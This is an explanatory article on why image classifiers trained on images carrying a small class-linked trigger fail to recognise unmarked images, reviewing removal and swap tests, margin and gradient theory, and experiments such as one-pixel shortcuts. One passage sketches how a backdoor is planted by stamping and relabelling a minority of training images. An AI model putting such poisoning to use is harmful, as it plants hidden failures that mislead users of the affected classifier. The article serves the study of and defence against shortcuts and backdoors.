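# Why a classifier trained on images with a small trigger can fail to recognise them without it

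## What it means for a classifier to depend on a trigger

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "yield sign". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which compute a score for each label from the pixel values using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by running a training procedure on images that people have already labelled, rather than by writing rules by hand. The procedure processes the images in batches, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels (this measure is called the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the procedure uses only pixels and labels, with no description of a stop sign, any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the labels can lower the loss.

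A large network can memorise its training images, so high accuracy on them is little evidence that it will recognise new ones. Developers therefore set aside part of the collection before training, usually at random, and measure accuracy on this held-out test set. A network that has only memorised its training images does badly on the test set. A good score means that the network's rule also works on new images collected in the same way from the same source.

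Suppose a team trains a classifier on four kinds of traffic sign (stop, yield, no entry and speed limit), with a thousand photographs of each. The camera used for the stop signs stamped a small yellow square in the corner of every photograph, and none of the other photographs have one. The square is a trigger, a small pattern that accompanies a label in the training images but is not part of the object. The octagonal outline and the word STOP are intended features, the properties the team wants the classifier to use. The classifier depends on the trigger to the extent that its answers change when the square is added or removed and the sign stays the same.

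### Why held-out images with the same trigger cannot expose the dependence

A random split puts images with yellow squares in both the training and test sets. One possible rule calls an image a stop sign when it shows a red octagon with the word STOP, and another does so when there is a yellow square in the corner. Both rules tell the other three signs apart by their appearance. The two rules give the same answer on every image in the team's collection, so their test accuracies are identical, and a larger test set from the same collection would not distinguish them.

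A few unstamped stop signs would hardly help the team distinguish the two rules by their test accuracy. The accuracies of two rules can differ by no more than the share of test images on which the rules disagree. If stop signs make up a quarter of the test set and the camera had failed to stamp 1% of them, the rules would disagree on one image in 400, so their accuracies would differ by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

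The standard definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which sorts decision rules by the data on which they work. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on held-out images from the same distribution, known as "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) test data. A shortcut works on both but fails on test data that differ systematically from the training data, known as "o.o.d." (out of distribution) test data. The intended solution works on all three. A shortcut's failure on o.o.d. data reveals a mismatch between the solution people intended and the one the network learned.

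Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network of three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once location no longer predicted the label, because it had learned location. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language companion to their paper, adds that shape and location are both valid solutions under the training conditions, so nobody should expect the network to favour shape, a preference that comes from the people who look at the pictures. The result also depends on the type of network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional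 network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

Which feature is "intended" depends on the task. If the team wanted to sort its photographs by camera, the yellow square would be the right feature and the octagon the distraction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes the same point about birds and their habitats. It also distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, though the word "shortcut" is often used for both. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, in which the label correlates with a feature irrelevant to the task. A shortcut exists only when a trained model bases its decisions on that correlation. The yellow squares in the team's folder make a shortcut possible, but the team has to test the classifier to find out whether it learned one.

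### The removal test and the swap test

A classifier can lose accuracy on unfamiliar images without relying on a shortcut. If the team tried its classifier on night photographs from another country, accuracy would probably fall for reasons unrelated to yellow squares. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which deals with audio rather than images, distinguishes general changes in the data, which degrade almost any model, from shortcuts, which cause selective failures. According to the paper, diagnosing a shortcut requires changing the suspected cue while preserving the evidence the model should use. Two tests change triggers in this way.

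The removal test compares accuracy on the same kind of images with and without the trigger. For the sign classifier, the team photographs stop signs with a camera that leaves no stamp. The share of these photographs that the classifier gets right is its trigger-free accuracy. The swap test puts the trigger of one class on images of another, here a yellow square on yield signs, and records whether the classifier's answer matches the trigger or the sign. The table gives invented figures for two classifiers that an ordinary test does not distinguish.

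| Test images (all figures invented) | Answer counted | Classifier that uses the square | Classifier that uses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the square (ordinary test) | "stop" | 99% | 98% |
| Yield signs without the square (ordinary test) | "yield" | 97% | 97% |
| Stop signs without the square (removal test) | "stop" | 4% | 97% |
| Yield signs with the square (swap test) | "yield" | 3% | 96% |
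| Yield signs with the square (swap test) | "stop" | 96% | 1% |

The last row matters because a foreign object in the corner might disturb the classifier even if it doesn't depend on the trigger. In that case the errors would be spread over several labels, whereas a classifier that depends on the trigger would mislabel the images as "stop". *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same logic to robots that follow instructions. In training, each task came with an irrelevant visual cue. The test pairs each task with another task's cue, and the paper reports both the success rate and how often the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training.

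The two tests can give different results because removal checks whether recognition needs the trigger, while swapping checks whether the trigger can override the object. A classifier that labels an image "stop" if it contains either the square or the octagon passes the removal test, because the octagon is enough, but fails the swap test on yield signs. A classifier that requires both the square and the octagon fails the removal test, because it misses unstamped stop signs, but passes the swap test, because stamped yield signs have no octagon.

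Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, ran both tests on real classifiers. They enlarged the images in CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each class its own mark. In the extreme version, the mark was one altered pixel among 50,176, with the same position and colour in every image of a class. The two networks they trained were nearly perfect when the right pixel was present. Accuracy fell to zero when they swapped pixels between classes, and to chance (10% for ten equally common classes) when they removed the pixel.

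The 0% accuracy is stronger evidence of dependence on the pixel than the 10%. A network that had learned nothing useful would still be right one time in ten by chance. A network that is wrong every time must be using some information consistently, and only the pixel indicates the wrong class. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) make this argument in *Hiding a plane with a pixel* and also report less clear-cut results. When the pixel's position and colour varied slightly from image to image, one of the two networks (ResNet-101) could still recognise some images without it, so dependence can be partial. When the mark was a faint layer of noise, the networks did worse on images with no noise than on images with another class's noise. The networks had never seen an unmarked image in training, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy when a mark is removed.

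Other versions of the swap idea don't add a mark. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used images in which two natural cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin texture, to measure which cue networks and people rely on. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) combines matched and conflicting cues with tests that suppress the texture or the object. For the sign classifier, suppressing the object would mean showing a yellow square without a sign behind it and checking whether the classifier still outputs "stop".

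Researchers often compare such classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s and that seemed to read and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported tests that in effect removed the cue Hans relied on. When Hans had to tap a number shown on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, he was right 89% of the time when he could still see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Smaller blinders, which Hans could perhaps peer over, had led some observers to conclude that he needed no visual signs. Similarly, removing only part of a trigger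 can make a classifier seem not to depend on it.

### Three ways a trigger can go with a label

How a classifier behaves without the trigger depends on which training images carried it and whether those images were labelled correctly. Three arrangements recur in the research, and they have different consequences.

**(a) Only one class carries the trigger.** The stop-sign example is one such case, as is the survey's example of a photographer's signature that appears on pictures of waterbirds but never on pictures of landbirds. The sign classifier has to learn what yield, no-entry and speed-limit signs look like, because only their appearance distinguishes them, but it need not learn what a stop sign looks like. Without the square, we should expect it to miss stop signs but still recognise the other three.

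Malhotra and Bowers tested a similar setup by marking three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with a pixel. The network reached nearly 90% accuracy on the seven unmarked classes. On the three marked classes it was nearly perfect with the pixel and fell below chance without it, probably because it had learned to treat a missing pixel as evidence for one of the unmarked classes. Learning shapes for seven classes did not carry over to the other three, even though a single network learned all ten at once. Average accuracy can hide this failure. If one of a hundred equally common classes is marked, losing that class entirely lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point, so the removal test has to measure accuracy for each class separately.

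**(b) Every class has its own trigger.** Suppose the stop signs have a yellow square, the yield signs a blue one, the no-entry signs a green one and the speed-limit signs a white one. The colour of the square then identifies the class, so the network can bring its loss close to zero without using the shape of any sign. Without the squares, accuracy should fall towards chance, here 25%. The answers need not be random, since a network that calls every unmarked photograph "yield" also scores 25%.

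The single-pixel experiment with ten marked classes had this form, and so did one version of the method in *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which was meant to let people publish photographs that would be useless for training. Huang and colleagues added a faint pattern to correctly labelled images, the same for all images of a class and too weak for people to notice. A standard network (ResNet-18) scored 94.95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images after ordinary training, but 16.42% after training on the altered images. Huang and colleagues explain that the pattern correlates directly with the label, so learning it reduces the training error, and that the test images lack it, which breaks the assumption that training and test data are alike.

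Both (a) and (b) assume full coverage, meaning that every image of a marked class carries its trigger. With partial coverage, some images of the class lack the trigger. Only the object predicts the label on those images, so the network can lower its training loss by learning to recognise the object.

**(c) A minority of images have the trigger and a wrong label.** Someone takes the team's photographs, this time free of stamps, adds a yellow square to 5% of them and relabels those "speed limit", whatever they show. This plants a backdoor, and researchers have done it to traffic sign classifiers. The other 95% have no square and are correctly labelled, so the network can fit them only by using the signs themselves. It should still recognise signs without the square, but should classify a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit".

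Huang and colleagues, citing five earlier papers, state that backdoor attacks do not harm performance on clean data, and for that reason they reject backdoors as a way to make photographs useless for training. The removal test therefore reveals the dependence in (a) and (b), where trigger-free accuracy is low, but not in a backdoored classifier, where it is high. The backdoored classifier's fault appears only when someone adds the square. Even then, a held-out set from the altered collection would count the fault as correct, because its stamped images carry the same false label that the classifier learned.

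## Theory: why training puts weight on the trigger

### A worked example with two features

Suppose we describe each photograph by two numbers, the strength of the trigger and how much the object's shape resembles a stop sign. Every stamped stop sign is at (a, 1), and every sign of another type is at (0, −1). The classes therefore differ by a in trigger strength and by 2 in shape. A linear classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the products and a constant b, and labels the photograph "stop" when the total is positive.

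Many straight lines separate the two points. The widest-margin boundary is the line that stays as far as possible from the nearest training points on both sides. With only two points, it cuts the segment between them in half at a right angle. The weights are then proportional to a and 2, the boundary passes through the midpoint (a/2, 0), and the score of an image with trigger strength x₁ and shape x₂ is proportional to

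a(x₁ − a/2) + 2x₂

An unmarked stop sign is the point (0, 1), so its score is proportional to 2 − a²/2. The classifier recognises it when a is below 2 and misses it when a is above 2, where the trigger separates the classes more widely than shape does. If we scale the scores so that the two training points get +1 and −1, the unmarked sign gets (4 − a²)/(4 + a²), which is +0.6 for a = 1 and about −0.38 for a = 3.

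Both classifiers classify all the training data correctly, and both give shape a positive weight. At a = 3 the classifier still misses the unmarked sign because the absence of the square counts as evidence against "stop" and outweighs the evidence from the octagon.

Suppose the training set also contains one unstamped stop sign, at (0, 1). It is the stop sign nearest to the other class, exactly 2 away along the shape axis. The widest-margin boundary becomes the line where shape equals zero, and the trigger's weight falls to zero. The number of stamped stop signs makes no difference, since only the nearest points determine the margin. If training always reached this boundary, one unstamped photograph of a stop sign would be enough to make the classifier recognise stop signs without the trigger.

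### Why gradient descent nears that boundary slowly

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that training finds the widest margin for linear classifiers whose training data a straight boundary can separate, even though the usual loss has no term for the margin. They studied gradient descent with the logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss most image classifiers use. Each training example's contribution to the weight update shrinks roughly as e to the power of minus its score. As the scores grow, almost all of the update comes from the examples with the smallest scores, which are those nearest the boundary.

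After t steps, the weights are approximately the widest-margin weights multiplied by log t, plus a remainder that grows much more slowly or not at all. For almost every dataset, the gap between the weights' direction and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore divides the loss by a thousand but only halves the gap. If a team stops training when the loss looks negligible, the boundary may still be far from the widest-margin one.

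The gap shrinks even more slowly in the three-point example. This is one of the exceptional datasets that Soudry and colleagues describe, where the gap shrinks only as (log log t)/log t. It is exceptional because the stamped stop signs lie exactly as far from the final boundary as the unstamped one but don't help determine it. In the coordinates used above, the trigger's weight never falls, because only stamped stop signs have a non-zero trigger value and each of them increases the weight at every step. Its share of the total weight goes to zero only because the shape weight grows faster.

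The theorem covers classifiers without the constant b. If training adjusts b like any other weight, it converges to a slightly different boundary that also keeps b small. In the two-point example, the unmarked sign then gets a score of 2/(a² + 2), which is always positive. The original result still holds if the team first centres the data by subtracting the average, so that zero lies midway between two equally common classes.

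| Trigger strength a | Score of the unmarked stop sign, centred data | Score with uncentred data and a trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 3 | −0.38 | +0.18 |
| 5 | −0.72 | +0.07 |

In both columns, the unmarked sign is classified as "stop" more weakly as the trigger strengthens, but the answer becomes wrong only with centring. Centring gives the missing square a negative value, which becomes evidence for the other class when multiplied by the trigger's weight. Developers usually centre pixel values. However, the exact threshold at a = 2 is specific to this toy model and should not be expected in a real network. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the preference for the widest margin is specific to gradient descent, and that popular variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, lead to different limits.

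### Geometric and statistical skew

The three-point example suggests that a few unstamped images should eventually be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examined why they often are not. Earlier theories had made the task hard in some way, for example by letting the intended feature predict the label only part of the time, so that a classifier aiming for accuracy had reason to use the other feature too. Nagarajan and colleagues ruled out such reasons with five conditions:

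- The intended feature determines the label perfectly.
- Its distribution is the same in training and testing.
- Within each class, the accidental feature is independent of the intended one.
- The accidental feature takes only two values in training.
- The classifier receives the two features as separate inputs, so it does not have to disentangle them.

The simplest dataset that meets the conditions has four points. The intended feature equals the label (+1 or −1). The accidental feature has size B, and its sign matches the label's with probability p and is opposite otherwise. As long as both kinds of example occur, the widest-margin classifier puts no weight on the accidental feature, just as in the three-point example.

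Handwritten digits gave a different result, although the task met the same conditions. The classifier had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. It received a large set of random features computed from each image, enough for a straight boundary to separate the classes, plus one extra number. This number matched the correct class in some of the training images and the wrong class in all of the test images. As the share of training images where it matched the correct class rose from 50% to 100%, the test accuracy of the widest-margin classifier steadily fell.

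Nagarajan and colleagues attribute such failures to two kinds of skew. Geometric skew arises because real images of one class differ from each other. Separating thousands of varied digits by shape takes larger weights than separating a few dozen, because each unusual digit adds a constraint. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the extra number to separate the majority and shape mainly to correct the few exceptions. The widest-margin boundary then relies on the extra number, so longer training does not remove that reliance. The four-point dataset has no geometric skew because the images within each group are identical, so separating the majority by shape takes no larger weights than separating the exceptions.

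Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose the training set contains 999 copies of the same stamped stop sign and one unstamped stop sign. The copies don't change the widest-margin boundary, but they account for 99.9% of the stop signs' effect on the weights at the start of training. Training therefore increases the weight on the trigger first and reverses this only at the logarithmic pace described above.

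Nagarajan and colleagues show that, on tasks that meet the five conditions, linear classifiers do not rely on the accidental feature when both skews are absent. Their proofs do not extend to deep networks, but in their experiments both skews also affect fully connected networks and ResNets. If accuracy on unstamped signs keeps rising slowly long after the training loss is close to zero, statistical skew is a likely cause, whereas a plateau fits geometric skew better.

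### The shared error and gradient starvation

The margin argument describes where training ends. The gradient of the loss shows how the trigger gets ahead during training. For each label c, the network's last layer computes a score s_c as a weighted sum of features h_k, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The cross-entropy loss is −log of the probability of the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the weight that connects feature k to label c is

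∂L/∂w_ck = (p_c − y_c) · h_k

where y_c is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The factor in brackets is the error, and it is the same for every feature in the image. Only h_k, the strength of the feature, differs. Once any feature has brought the error close to zero, the updates to all the other features nearly stop, however informative those features are.

In the two-point example, suppose a = 3 and the data are centred, so that the stamped stop sign is at (1.5, 1) and the other sign is at (−1.5, −1). Before training, all weights are zero and the error on each sign is 0.5. When the stamped sign's score reaches 4, the error is 0.018 and updates are about 28 times smaller than at the start. The trigger's weight is then 1.85 and the shape's weight is 1.23. If the training images had no trigger, the shape's weight would have to reach 4 for the loss to be as low. A stop sign without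 the trigger is at (−1.5, 1) and scores −1.54, so it is classified as the other sign.

Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, describe how a network that minimises cross-entropy using only some of the useful features fails to discover the others. They also proved that certain statistical structures in the training data should produce this effect. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that the proof's conditions are hard to interpret. The proof also concerns a regime in which the weights barely move from their starting values and networks do not learn new features from the data.

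The trigger cannot reduce the error on an unstamped stop sign, so that image keeps increasing the shape weight after the stamped images have little effect on it. Its effect shrinks as the number of other images in the average grows, which is one reason coverage matters so much. The argument depends on a loss that measures only the probability of the correct label, so it does not apply to generative classifiers, which model the whole image.

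Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a similar rule for animal learning in 1972. In their model, an animal updates its association with each cue in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the combined prediction of all the cues present. This explains "blocking", in which an animal that already expects a shock after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. In a classifier's training images, the trigger and the ordinary features are usually both present from the start, so the trigger has to be learned faster to have a similar effect.

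### Simplicity bias and availability

A linear classifier gives shape too little weight, but still some. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found networks that gave the more complex features no weight. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five stripes needs four.

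One of their datasets used real images. Each picture stacked a handwritten digit and a small photograph, with zero always paired with a car and one with a truck. Each half predicted the label, so a network could use either or both.

Shah and colleagues replaced only one feature in each test image with the same feature from a randomly chosen test image, to find out which feature the network used. In a balanced two-class task, half the images then carry the feature of the wrong class. If accuracy drops to 50% when they shuffle the digits and does not change when they shuffle the photographs, the network relies only on the digits. They also checked whether the network's scores stayed the same, since a small influence could change the scores without changing accuracy. Unlike removing a trigger, this test leaves a normal-looking version of both features in every image, so unfamiliar blanks cannot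 explain a drop in accuracy.

The networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature. On the stacked images this was the digit, and shuffling the cars and trucks made essentially no difference. They did this even on some synthetic datasets where it lowered their accuracy. Shah and colleagues had made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95%, while each of the striped features allowed 100%.

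This result conflicts with a naive reading of the margin argument. A preference for wide margins in the space of images should favour a boundary that also uses the stripes, because it would lie further from every training image. Morwani and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two for networks with one hidden layer. In the limit of infinite width, with initial weights set in a standard way, if training converges, the network reaches the widest margin relative to the size of its parameters, which need not be the widest margin between images. They prove that when one input coordinate separates the classes with a single cut and the others separate them only with curved or broken boundaries, the trained network depends on that one coordinate alone, however many other useful coordinates there are.

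The theorem assumes that the features are independent within each class, which is false for the parts of a real object. It also requires the simple coordinate to separate the classes by a gap at least comparable to the spread of the other coordinates, so it does not cover a trigger that is simple but very faint.

How much of the object a network ignores depends on how far the trigger narrows down the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined digits with photographs so that each digit narrowed the label down to two candidates. For example, one digit appeared with cars and cats, and another with trucks and dogs. The network used the digit to pick the pair and the photograph to decide within it. When a picture of a dog came with the digit for cars and cats, the network classified it as a cat 99% of the time. On test images that mixed digits and photographs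 freely, its accuracy was 49%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Yet it distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the other network. It had learned this distinction because the digit didn't provide it, but it largely failed to use the differences between cars and trucks or between cats and dogs, which the digit already separated. If stop and yield signs shared the same yellow square, we should expect a classifier to learn how those two differ from each other but not how they differ from signs without the square.

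The number of pieces in a boundary is one measure of how easily a network can use a feature, but there are others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a model can extract and use it). The yellow square and the octagon have the same predictivity when coverage is full, but the square always has the same colour and position, while the octagon's appearance varies with distance, angle and light.

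Hermann and colleagues varied predictiveness and availability independently by generating datasets with two features, one more predictive and the other more available. Linear models showed relatively little bias towards the more available feature, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias. The strength a in the worked example contributes to availability, but it cannot be the only factor. The networks that Malhotra and Bowers trained relied completely on a single pixel, which is a minute difference by any measure of distance between images, so a cue can evidently make up for its small size by being constant.

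### A theorem about a shortcut in the XOR problem

Until recently, proofs of how simplicity bias develops covered only linear models or simplified versions of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network through all of training. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two: +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, where it has the opposite sign. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

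The network has two layers and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples instead of all of them. Each step uses fresh examples, so the network cannot memorise. Margalit Glasgow had earlier shown that, without a shortcut, such a network learns XOR from only slightly more than d examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the shortcut is present and λ is small enough, training on the same order of examples makes the network depend entirely on the shortcut. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and to 0% where it is wrong.

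Training passes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that helps the unit predict the label.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but the push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d, because a single number that matches the label is useful immediately while two numbers are useful only in combination. By the end of this phase the network's answers already follow the shortcut.
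3. In the last phase, which takes up most of training, the error on the majority has become small. The growth of the shortcut slows down, and the growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as the network's confidence in the shortcut rises.

The last phase is a form of gradient starvation, proved here for a network that learns its own features. But starvation does not explain all of the slow start, because in the second phase XOR is behind even though nothing suppresses it.

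The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d. Examples with a wrong shortcut produce large errors, and this condition keeps their combined pull weaker than the majority's remaining pull. The condition describes behaviour as d grows, so it doesn't give a safe or unsafe percentage of exceptions for images of a particular size.

When λ stays fixed instead, the shortcut weights stop growing once the network's confidence in the shortcut matches the shortcut's actual reliability. The exceptions then go on pushing the XOR weights up. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they analyse an idealised single unit in which the XOR weight grows at the rate

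R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. By this formula, cutting the exceptions from 10% to 1% makes the growth about four times slower, and cutting them to 0.1% makes it about 29 times slower. In their simulations with d = 100, XOR stayed suppressed when 10% of the examples were exceptions, but with a larger share several units began to learn it at around step 500. The network then split into units that computed XOR and units that followed the shortcut, so it could classify correctly without having forgotten the shortcut.

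This result may not apply to photographs, because it covers only two-layer networks, inputs made of +1s and −1s, and one shortcut competing with one signal. Its exceptions also carry the wrong class's shortcut value, like a yield sign with a yellow square, whereas the exceptions under partial coverage are usually images with no trigger at all.

### When more data changes the feature a network uses

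Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, leave out the dynamics and ask which rule gives the shortest description of the training labels. Imagine sending the labels to a colleague who already has the images. You could send a rule for predicting the labels and then a correction for whatever the rule gets wrong. The total length in bits is

cost of describing the rule + N × average cost of correcting one label

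where N is the number of training images. A simple rule is cheap to describe but may need many corrections. The first cost is fixed and the second grows with N, so a simple but imperfect rule wins on small datasets and a complex but accurate rule wins on large ones. Setting the two totals equal gives the size at which the preference changes:

N* = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per label)

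As an invented example, suppose a task has two equally common classes, the rule "yellow square means stop" takes 200 bits to describe, and a perfect rule based on shape takes 5,000. If the square rule is right for 90% of the images in each class, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, and the switch to the shape rule comes at roughly 10,000 images. If it is right for 99%, corrections take about 0.08 bits per label, and the switch comes at roughly 59,000. If it is always right, the shape rule saves no corrections and the switch never comes, so collecting more images with the same camera would not help.

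Marty and colleagues tested whether trained networks follow this trade-off. The networks had to classify handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two hidden groups, and the link between the digit's colour and the label in one group was the reverse of the link in the other. A pattern in the rightmost column of pixels revealed the image's group, because the patterns for each group came from a separate bank.

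In the first scenario the groups were unequal in size, so colour alone matched the label 75% of the time, and the margin held no useful pattern. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on many. In the second scenario colour alone did not predict the label, and the digit matched it only 85% of the time because of label noise. Colour and the margin pattern together gave the label exactly, but using them meant memorising 100 patterns. Networks relied on the digit when trained on intermediate amounts of data, and on the colour and pattern together when trained on more. Extra data can therefore increase dependence on an added pattern when the pattern is hard to learn and more reliable than the object.

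Marty and colleagues predicted the switching points from separate measurements. For each feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the excess loss the networks incurred before learning it. They used this sum as the description length of the rule. Across many settings of noise and pattern complexity, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

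The agreement is impressive, but the measure of simplicity comes from the same kind of network whose behaviour it predicts. The theory can predict when a network will stop using a trigger that it learns quickly, but it doesn't explain why the network learns that trigger quickly. Its candidate rules also use one kind of feature at a time, whereas the real networks shifted gradually, mixing old and new features around the switch. The tests used small fully connected networks on 32 by 32 pixel images because estimating simplicity requires training a great many networks.

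### Predictions that can tell the accounts apart

If every training image carries a simple trigger, none of the accounts gives a reason to expect that more images from the same source would make the network stop relying on it. The accounts differ on what happens when some training images lack the trigger or have labels that contradict it, and on how completely the network should depend on it.

The accounts differ in how the number of exceptions and their share matter. For the widest-margin boundary in the three-point example, a single exception is enough. In the XOR model, the share determines how fast the intended feature grows. In the compression account, a constant share is enough once the dataset is large enough. An experimenter can vary the number alone by adding stamped and unstamped images in fixed proportion, and the share alone by adding only stamped images. Measuring trigger-free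 accuracy repeatedly during each run would also show whether the classifier learns late to recognise images without the trigger, as the analysis of XOR with a fixed share of exceptions predicts.

Batch size may also affect whether a network learns the shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat training images as players in a game whose strategies reinforce either a part of the network that uses the shortcut or a part that uses the intended feature. They conclude that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the intended feature. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the dependence on colour, and random noise added to the images increased it. The analysis assumes that the two parts of the network exist and are separate.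 Its conclusion may not conflict with the XOR theorem, in which SGD on batches learns the shortcut, because that theorem requires very large batches, whose gradients contain little randomness, and almost no exceptions to the shortcut. Repeating the XOR simulations with small batches would show whether the two results conflict.

The accounts also give different predictions of how dependence on the trigger changes as the trigger gets stronger. In the linear example, the score of an unmarked sign declines smoothly, and shape always keeps some weight. Results from Shah et al. and Morwani et al. suggest that a nonlinear network may stop using shape completely when the trigger is simple enough. Training a series of networks on triggers of increasing size or contrast, and testing each one on unmarked images, would show whether the decline is gradual or sudden. These experiments would have to vary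 the trigger's consistency separately from its strength, because both affect its availability.

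## Experiments with small visible triggers

To test whether a trigger alone can make a classifier fail, researchers mark the training images in a public photograph collection according to their labels, train a network on them, and test it on unmarked photographs. They train a second network the same way on the original collection. The photographs, labels and training procedure are the same in both runs, so the mark must cause any large difference in accuracy on unmarked photographs. A watermark found in an existing collection gives weaker evidence, because the watermarked photographs may differ from the rest in other ways.

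Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured more precisely how reliable a cue has to be, and have reopened an older debate about whether the type of network matters.

### One altered pixel per class

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the clearest case in *One-Pixel Shortcut*. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel is about a thousandth of the image. For each of the ten classes, they chose one pixel position and one colour as the trigger, and set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. They left all the labels correct.

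ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, scored 94.01% on unaltered test images after ordinary training and 15.56% after training on the altered images. Random guessing would score 10%. The networks trained on altered images reached very high training accuracy after only a few passes through the training set, much faster than networks trained on the originals. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other networks and with the first 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, where random guessing would score 1%.

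| Network | Collection | Accuracy on unaltered test images after ordinary training | The same after training with one altered pixel per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 94.10% | 11.45% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 96.08% | 12.76% |
| CVT-7-4 (transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| CCT-7-3×1 (transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 88.98% | 17.95% |
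| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.18% | 9.68% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 64.26% | 10.38% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 75.14% | 11.48% |

A single pixel affected vision transformers almost as badly as it did the convolutional networks. Some researchers had expected transformers to be less sensitive to changes in the data because they divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other, instead of sliding small filters across it. Six versions of WideResNet, from 0.37 million to 145.84 million parameters, scored between 14.74% and 21.75%, with no trend by size. On the ImageNet subset, the networks kept about ten times chance accuracy, so they had learned something about the objects, though far less than the same networks learned from unaltered photographs.

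A low score on unaltered images could mean that the alteration had spoiled the training photographs. Wu and colleagues tested this by running the ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images on the altered training images, and it classified 99.52% of them correctly. This network had already seen the same photographs without the altered pixel, so the figure does not measure recognition of new objects, but it does show that the intended features were still present and usable. The network trained on the altered images had seen each of them 200 times with the correct label, yet it classified only 15.48% of the same photographs correctly once the original pixels were restored.

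### Moving the pixels to other images

Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the swap test. They shuffled the alterations so that each photograph received one made for another photograph, then measured how often the network's answer matched the class the alteration came from. With ten equally common classes, a network that classifies by the object should match the pixel's class about 10% of the time by chance. The ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images matched it 9.82% of the time, while the one trained on altered images matched it 72.43% of the time.

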